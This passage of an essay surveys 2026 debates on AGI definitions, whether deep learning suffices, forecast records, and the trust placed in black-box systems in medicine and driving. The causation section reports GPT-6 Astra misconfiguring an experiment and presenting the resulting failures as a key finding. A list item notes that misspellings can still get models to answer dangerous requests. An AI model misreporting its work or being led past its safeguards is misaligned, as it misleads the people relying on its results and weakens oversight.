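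The benchmark quickly stopped separating the best models. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. By mid-November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't show which harness was used for each score, so a change of harness may account for part of the rise.

#### Critics with different definitions

Most of the critics agreed that OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra was AGI, but they used different definitions. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and it couldn't. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation, judged the claim by the definition in OpenAI's own charter. By that definition, the launch demonstrations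 were suggestive at best. Astra could draft a tax return and lay out a circuit board, but Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) cautioned that it remained to be seen how well it would do such work in the real world without serious errors.

Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But he turned to ten tasks he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, rather than the ten abilities he had endorsed a year earlier. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses him of shifting the debate, since several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

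The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Others include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid for. The Society found evidence for some of the proposed parts of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. Astra's scores were also uneven, with OpenAI reporting 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench.

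The Society also warned about which system gets credit for a result. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems can together show most of the abilities on a list even if no single system does.

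### What has hung on the word

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* explains that the companies' original agreement would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a measure that suits a contract because accountants can check it. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this measure because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

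In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) took those words to mean that the AGI condition was gone. By September, Brockman could therefore say, without triggering a contractual dispute, that AGI had arrived. He described AGI to journalists as more of a "mission concept".

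In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is mainly a marketing label for a mixed group of technologies. They think talk of AGI makes products look more capable than they are and distracts from the harm those products already do. They also distrust the idea of general intelligence because intelligence tests have long been used to support racism and eugenics. They would drop these terms, name the task a system automates, and ask who benefits.

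Their argument works well against a slogan like Huang's, which didn't describe what Astra could do. The objection to intelligence testing is also directly relevant to the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, which comes from that tradition. It is a reason to be wary of ranking minds by a single total score, but it doesn't show that nobody can measure memory or reasoning. The marketing objection has a limit too, because a model that solves unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people has a surprising ability, whatever its makers call it.

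Defenders of the term reply that a vague idea can still guide research. Aguilera Briones calls AGI "indispensable to current discourse" but unfit for judging claims as it stands, and recommends what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more precise one for a particular purpose. Turing did something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. ARC Prize, a current example, designs each benchmark around the remaining gap between AI and AGI. This led it to count how many moves a player needs, which ordinary tests of success don't measure.

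The example only partly supports the reply. ARC Prize could have described its goal as "learning as efficiently as a person" and built the same games. The useful part was the comparison with people, which researchers can make without the word AGI.

### Whether the frameworks reduced the disagreement

So far the cognitive frameworks have made the disagreement more precise but haven't reduced it much. In 2023, someone who doubted that GPT-4 was generally intelligent might have said only that something was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues could specify what GPT-5 lacked, above all the ability to store new memories, and people who had argued for years accepted their assessment. The remaining disputes are also easier to state. Fourati disagrees with them about how far strengths can offset weaknesses, and Google DeepMind differs from them partly over whether a model's tools count as part of its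 mind.

But the frameworks had little influence on the argument about Astra. Brockman and Huang used neither, though both were available. Marcus preferred another test to the one he had helped write. The Google DeepMind framework had no scores for real systems, and the other framework's only published scores were for models one and three years old. ARC Prize had more influence with a much narrower test because it had results for Astra.

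A small trial would show whether the ten abilities can serve as a common measure. Hendrycks and colleagues could ask several graders, half convinced that AGI has arrived and half not, to score the same current model separately, first without its tools and then with them. If the two groups' totals were close, the groups would agree about the model and could argue openly about the pass mark. If the totals differed mainly on memory, and only when the model had its tools, the groups would know exactly where they disagree.

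## Is deep learning enough for general intelligence?

People can agree on a definition of AGI and still disagree about how to build it. Marcus and Bengio both endorsed a list of ten abilities, but that doesn't settle whether deep learning could ever produce all of them. The dispute has changed since 2019, as AI systems have done many things that sceptics doubted they could do, and the most capable ones now combine a trained network with other software.

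### The current positions

Optimists think that today's methods will be enough if companies keep improving them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looks back at a version of this argument that he published in March 2025. He had put a significant chance on AGI by 2030, because he expected four sources of progress to continue through 2028. So far, all four have:

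- *Pretraining:* A network learns to predict more data, using more computing power.
- *Reinforcement learning:* The developer rewards the model for good answers, so that it gives more of them.
- *Test-time compute:* The model reasons for longer before it answers.
- *Agent scaffolding:* A harness lets the model use tools and keep working on a long task.

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus each think something different is missing. LeCun wants world models, which predict how a situation will change. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from experience, by acting and seeing what happens. Language models start by imitating what people wrote, and they usually stop learning after release. Marcus still wants symbolic machinery, and he partly credits the proof checker Lean for Claude's success with the Riemann hypothesis.

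Of the three, only Marcus objects to deep learning as such. LeCun would build world models out of neural networks, and reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, often trains networks too. Even if LeCun or Sutton is right about language models, that wouldn't show that deep learning is insufficient. LeCun and Marcus also disagree with each other. By 2018 LeCun was promoting networks that learn by predicting the next frame of a video, so that people don't have to label the data. Marcus replied in *Deep Learning* that this was useful, but that such networks would still need a great deal of data and lack explicit variables.

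Developers have since partly met Sutton's objection by using reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from trial and error. But most of this learning happens before release. In the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which suggests that it kept little from its experience after release.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that slower change in people and organisations will limit how fast it affects society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. A better model wouldn't remove that delay, but reforming how companies test drugs might. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a system could meet a demanding definition of AGI years before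 most people noticed much difference, so slow economic change would be poor evidence that deep learning had failed.

### What happened to Marcus's ten concerns

In January 2018 Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning and wrote that it "may well be approaching a wall". Nine of his ten headings describe deep learning "thus far", so later progress can't show that he was wrong about 2018. But he also concluded that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI, and later progress is relevant to that claim.

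| Concern | Marcus's illustration | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It needs too much data | A person can learn the made-up word "schmister" from one definition | Partly overcome |
| It learns superficially and transfers poorly | Irrelevant sentences cut average accuracy on a reading test from 75% to 36% | Largely overcome in language models |
| It has no natural way to handle hierarchy | A sentence with one clause inside another | Largely overcome in language |
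| It struggles with open-ended inference | Telling "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" | Models handle the example, but "open-ended" is too vague to judge |
| People can't see how it works | Doctors may want to know why a system made a diagnosis | Persists, although researchers can read some structures inside networks |
| It makes poor use of prior knowledge | Fixing a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes | Overcome for everyday knowledge, but not for knowledge that designers want to build in |
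| It can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words, but growing tall doesn't teach them words | Models can explain the example, but "inherently" is too vague to judge |
| It presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season | Hard to judge, because most tests have fixed rules |
| People can't fully trust its answers | A network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Persists |
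| It is hard to engineer with | Aircraft designers can build on guarantees about each part, but users of machine learning can't | Persists |

Marcus wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A current language model can do this at once, and will correctly deny that a 30-year-old is a schmister, but only after training on far more text than a person needs. Whether deep learning is still "data hungry" therefore depends on whether the earlier training counts. Optimists tend to look at how much data a trained model needs to learn one more thing, and pessimists at how much it needed to become capable of learning it.

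Common sense is the clearest case in which results countered an argument against deep learning. Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried using deep learning to answer such questions, and he took them as a sign that AI also needed "entirely different sorts of tools." Language models now answer them easily, having learned from text. The narrower complaint that designers have no straightforward way to write Newton's laws into a network still holds, and the network has to learn physics from its training data instead.

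Marcus proposed testing transfer by whether learning one video game helps a system play another that looks quite different. Blüml and colleagues found in 2025 that systems trained only to play Atari still do badly when someone alters a game. General-purpose models have done far better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best of them went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is popular, so the models' training data may have included a lot about it. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence, because those games were unfamiliar. But neither result shows that playing one game made a model better at another.

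Causation is harder to assess. A model can explain that growing up makes children both taller and better at words. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI saw GPT-6 Astra confuse cause and effect when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Human researchers make such mistakes too, so the episode doesn't show that Astra has no grasp of causes. It isn't clear what evidence would show that a network distinguishes causes "inherently".

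#### The experts' list

The 40 limitations that Cremer collected from experts in 2019 and 2020 have had a similar fate. Here are six of them:

- *Grammar:* Overcome for practical purposes.
- *Variable binding:* Largely overcome in simple tasks, as McCoy and colleagues found when they edited variables inside GPT-OSS.
- *Disentangled representations*, which keep separate features apart so that one can change without the others: Partly overcome. McCoy and colleagues' edits usually worked, but not always.
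- *Long-term planning:* Partly overcome. Models can carry out long software tasks, but are less reliable when they have to decide what is worth doing.
- *Adversarial attacks:* Persist. A misspelling can still lead a model to answer a dangerous request.
- *Conscious perception:* Impossible to judge, because researchers have no agreed test for it.

Cremer also asked her experts why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. A model can now write one in seconds, but not necessarily a good one. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

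Deep learning networks can now do most of the specific tasks that people said they couldn't do. The limitations that clearly remain tend to concern what people can know or guarantee about a network. A network could have general intelligence without such knowledge or guarantees, so these limitations matter more to whether people can trust it.

### The record of forecasts

Predictions offer a stricter test than lists of weaknesses because they come with numbers and dates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months usually took between six and 18.

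| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
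| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He blames two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains. A rise from 2% to 4% can be read as a gain of two points, which suggests that 10% will become 12%, or as a doubling, which suggests that it will become 20%. The doubling turned out to be a better guide. He correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

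"Almost everyone" is too strong. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. That group therefore expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd expected a year later. Its largest error was still an underestimate, as Todd describes, of 20 percentage points on a cybersecurity benchmark.

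These results are evidence against predictions that deep learning would stall soon after 2018, but they are weaker evidence that it will reach AGI. People can only score forecasts about things they can measure, such as benchmarks and revenue, and a system might keep improving on all of these while lacking an ability that none of them measures.

#### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath problems have known answers. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving them and having a new idea, and few people expected AI to close that gap soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

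In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Marcus had called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

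This shows that a system built around a deep network can produce new mathematics of the highest importance, a question that arguments had not settled. The claim that such systems can only rearrange what they have read is no longer tenable, at least in mathematics. The result doesn't show how much the network contributed by itself, since Claude had both human guidance and Lean when it worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

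Mathematics also suits these methods unusually well. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can check a formal proof or a numerical answer immediately, so the model can practise on vast numbers of problems. No program can check whether a research question is worth asking or whether a chart makes its point clearly, so developers have to rely on human judgement, which is slower and less reliable.

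### Work that no program can check

Epoch AI tested models on this harder kind of work by giving them tasks its own employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one.

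Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

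As Hong and colleagues point out, 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to automating a job, because the remaining items may be the hardest. A simple calculation shows another reason. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others:

chance of meeting all ten = 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 1.3%

If a model has an 82% chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all ten is about 14%. At 98% each, it is about 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but a model can still improve steadily for a long time while failing nearly every task, and then begin to pass many of them within a short period. Epoch has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and has partly automated that step.

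Freelance work shows a similar pattern. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures how often an AI agent's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article cites an earlier test of models including GPT-5, in which the best agent met this standard on only 2.5% of 240 projects. The newest models do substantially better.

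Kapoor and colleagues believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. The gap is real, but it is hard to tell whether it is growing. Scores on many checkable benchmarks are already close to 100%, leaving little room to rise, and Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose 17 points between the October and November versions. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the researcher Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", a fair description of a system that is so good at some things and still unreliable at others.

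The work test also bears on Kapoor and colleagues' other claim, that organisations will hold back AI's effects. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that the effects lag because AI's work often isn't good enough yet. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at how quickly organisations adopt a model once it reaches the required standard. If they adopt it quickly, quality was the obstacle. Epoch quickly began to automate its charts, but it is a group of AI researchers making charts for its own use. A hospital or a court would probably take much longer.

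None of this shows whether deep learning is enough. An optimist can treat Epoch's results as a list of what models will learn next, while a pessimist can say that models lack judgement and that more training won't give them any. These views lead to different predictions, and if scores on new open-ended tasks keep rising as fast as they did that autumn, the pessimist's view will become hard to defend.

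### How "deep learning" came to include more

The definition of deep learning has changed, as has the evidence about it. In 2018 Marcus wrote that deep learning, as people mainly used it, was "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns, based on sample data". He acknowledged other uses, such as generating images, but left them aside as less popular. Three years later Cremer defined it more broadly, as training a many-layered network end to end through differentiable steps, which are calculations smooth enough for backpropagation to work. She warned that the definition would change and that "deep learning" might soon refer to different algorithms.

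Each source of progress on Todd's list stretches the term to a different extent:

- Pretraining is deep learning by any definition, although predicting text is a long way from sorting pictures into categories.
- Reinforcement learning changes where the training signal comes from, but it still adjusts a network's weights. Marcus himself treated DQN, which learned this way, as an example of deep learning.
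- Test-time compute uses the same trained network for longer. If a separate program searches through the possibilities, as in AlphaGo, the system also contains a conventional algorithm.
- Agent scaffolding is ordinary software. The tools it provides, such as a code interpreter or Lean, are symbolic systems that people wrote.

Both sides can therefore say events proved them right. Optimists can point out that a deep network is still at the centre of every leading system and that nobody had to build variables into it by hand. Marcus can point out that he called for hybrids in 2018 and that the best systems now use symbolic tools. These claims are compatible, and anyone who claims no more than this now disagrees with the other side only about what to call the systems.

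Marcus's 2018 paper, however, made the more specific claim that researchers should regard deep learning as one tool among many, "a power screwdriver" to be used alongside hammers, wrenches and pliers. In a current coding agent, the network reads the request, chooses which tools to use and writes the programs it runs, although the harness controls what happens between steps. The network's role is therefore closer to that of the worker than that of the screwdriver. Marcus was right that such systems would benefit from other tools, but he underestimated how much of the work the network would do.

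### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has also tried to fix the terms of the argument in advance. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and was optimistic about AI progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall into three groups by the level of human ability they require:

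- *Ordinary adults:* Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- *Experts:* Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or by talking to a non-expert.
- *The most proficient people:* Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can verify.

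If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In an ordinary wager on those terms, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

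The rules address several familiar excuses. A company can't enter ten completely separate systems, but it can adapt a system to a task with modest resources. The guideline is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A task also counts if AI could do it but nobody has bothered to build the product. A panel of judges whom both men accept will decide. Marcus and Brundage have also tightened the wording. The obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* for length and quality, and in the proof test the AI must correctly convert all 20 papers, which will come from different areas of mathematics. The papers may draw only on theorems that are already in formal libraries or can be reached with a limited amount of extra reading.

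The bet is still open. Even if AI can do all six tasks in the easier groups, it must also do two of the four hardest for Brundage to win. Converting proofs looks the most likely of these, because AI has already helped put the Riemann hypothesis proof into a form that Lean can check. Scientific discovery is less clear. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but the task requires a paradigm-shifting result "with little or no human involvement". The judges will also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer or Oscar calibre, which careful wording could not settle beforehand.

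GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a model could do the video game task, one of the easier ones, though the ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and many commercial games require fast reactions. Success on the biographies and legal briefs depends mainly on whether a model can stop inventing facts. The coding task requires 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code, which most human programmers could not write.

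The terms of the bet don't mention deep learning. If Brundage wins, Marcus could accept that AI had achieved generality and still say that hybrid systems had achieved it, as he said of Claude Code. To test that claim, they would have to specify which tools a system may use and ask the judges to test it on each task with and without those tools.

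## Can deep learning be trusted where mistakes are costly?

Under the Marcus–Brundage bet, an AI system can fail two tasks in ten and still count as general. People who treat patients or build driverless cars need a far lower failure rate, and they disagree about what evidence of that is sufficient. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or missed case could be too many.

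There are two main answers. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should use models that people can inspect. The philosopher Alex John London thinks that thorough testing can justify using a system nobody can explain.

### Models that people can inspect

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are usually the first kind. Her main example, COMPAS, is the second. It is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, and it needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a model that a learning algorithm produced from data on one Florida county. That model predicts an arrest within two years for three groups, and no arrest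 for everyone else:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- people with more than three earlier offences

On that county's data, the two models have similar error rates. But anyone can check the short one by hand and see what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

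Rudin disputes the common belief that a model simple enough to inspect must be less accurate, at least for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained much more by studying the results, which exposed faults in the data. She also argues that when data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well, and that a large and varied collection of good models probably includes a simple one. This makes it reasonable to look for a simple model, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

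Rudin also rejects the usual remedy of building a second, simpler model that imitates the black box and calling it an explanation. An imitation that agrees with the original on 90% of decisions is wrong about the other 10%. Even an imitation that matches every prediction can mislead people about how the original works. If the original uses age and criminal record, which are correlated with race, the imitation could use race instead.

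Rudin's evidence is weaker for deep learning than for courtroom scores. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it with a simple model shows little about neural networks. For images, where deep learning has a clear advantage, she cites networks that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, such as a bird's head with the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. They were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. That is encouraging, but identifying birds is much simpler than driving a car or taking a patient's history. Rudin accepts that some applications might need a complete black box, though she had never come across such an application.

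### Reliability without explanation

London argued in 2019 that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concluded that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model can lead to avoidable deaths.

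One case challenges both views. A neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They survived more often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about how patients fare under standard care, and that the error would be to use its prediction for a different decision. He is right about the error, but somebody has to notice it, which is much easier when people can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

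London doesn't think a high benchmark score is enough. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks researchers have validated it for. He also wants developers to test it on varied data, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Rudin and London therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an inspectable model performs equally well. He objects to choosing a *less accurate* model, so he could accept her rule. They disagree only when the black box is more accurate, and Rudin thinks this happens much less often than most people assume.

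Other writers take positions in between. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this preference seriously. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* holds that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. After reviewing the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation. This distinction is useful, but a doctor who always accepts a system's advice provides little protection against its mistakes.

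### Hinton's surgeon

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton asked people on Twitter to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon who cured 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cured 90% but couldn't explain how it worked. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

It is a good question for anyone who thinks explanation should always come first. But it takes for granted several things that people would have to find out or decide:

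- *The surgeons treat similar patients.* Suppose both cure 95% of early cancers and 50% of advanced ones. If eight in nine of the AI's patients have early cancer, it will cure 90% overall. If only two in three of the human's patients do, the human will cure 80%. The surgeons are equally good.
- *The rates are accurate.* With 100 patients each, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points, as large as the difference itself.
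- *The rates will hold for the next patient.* That patient may have a rarer cancer, or go to a hospital with different equipment.
- *No inspectable system does as well.* This is the very point that Rudin disputes.
- *Only the cure rate matters.* Patients may also care whether anyone can learn from a failed operation, and who is responsible for it.

Human surgeons are partly black boxes too. They can give reasons for what they do, but London points out that clinical judgement often relies on associations in a doctor's brain that nobody else can examine.

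If every assumption holds, banning the AI surgeon would be hard to defend. The main difficulty is establishing the first three assumptions from a record of past cases.

### What a track record can prove

Suppose a system has handled n cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5%:

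(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on p after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. This means 300 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

No test record, however long, brings the bound on the error rate down to zero, so testing will never satisfy anyone who thinks a single error is too many. Inspection won't satisfy them either, because models simple enough to inspect also make mistakes.

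The formula also holds only if future cases resemble past ones. Marcus's copying network might copy thousands of new even numbers correctly and still fail on the first odd one. Rare conditions cause a milder version of this problem. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 1,000 cases, there is a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) that 300 cases won't include it, so a system that fails every time the situation arises could still have a perfect record.

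Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and identified the type of machine. That clue might work well in one hospital and fail in another. More tests at the first hospital wouldn't reveal the problem, but checking what the network relied on could. Rudin says that even an imperfect explanation would have exposed it. Inspection can therefore warn of failures before they happen, though testing is still useful because it can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for.

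Developers also replace their systems often. A track record applies only to the version that produced it, because an update may fix one fault and introduce another.

### Evidence from medicine, roads and software

#### Microsoft's diagnostic system

On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check them. Microsoft tested it on a simulation called SDBench. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how SDBench turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The person or AI system being tested asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file gives out information on request.

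In *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), Park (박, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. General physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of US emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Letting the doctors look things up cut the system's advantage from nearly fourfold to a little over twofold. Park relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the advantage might shrink further against specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases. The choice of cases is a bigger worry than their number, since with 304 cases the margin of error on the 83% is only about four points. Every case had a diagnosis interesting enough to publish, whereas most people who see a doctor have something ordinary. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often the system would send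 a healthy person for needless tests.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients, the kind of evidence London asks for. Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case it correctly suspected that a patient's history of lupus explained the illness. But the hospital had already treated that patient, so the model's answer could not affect the patient's care.

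These results are strong enough to justify trials in hospitals with doctors supervising, but they don't yet show that the system could safely work alone there.

#### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has much more real-world experience. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

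On 11 November 2026 California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody crashed or was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

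The crash figures and the ban are consistent, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on average and still behave dangerously in an unusual situation. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so a count of injury crashes wouldn't include them. California's response resembles London's remedy, since it stopped the cars from driving where they had shown a weakness and let them continue elsewhere.

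Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a driving record long enough to show a reduction in injuries can be too short to show one in deaths. Even if a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on its death rate would be 3 / 270 million, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the average on American roads.

#### Success half the time and most of the time

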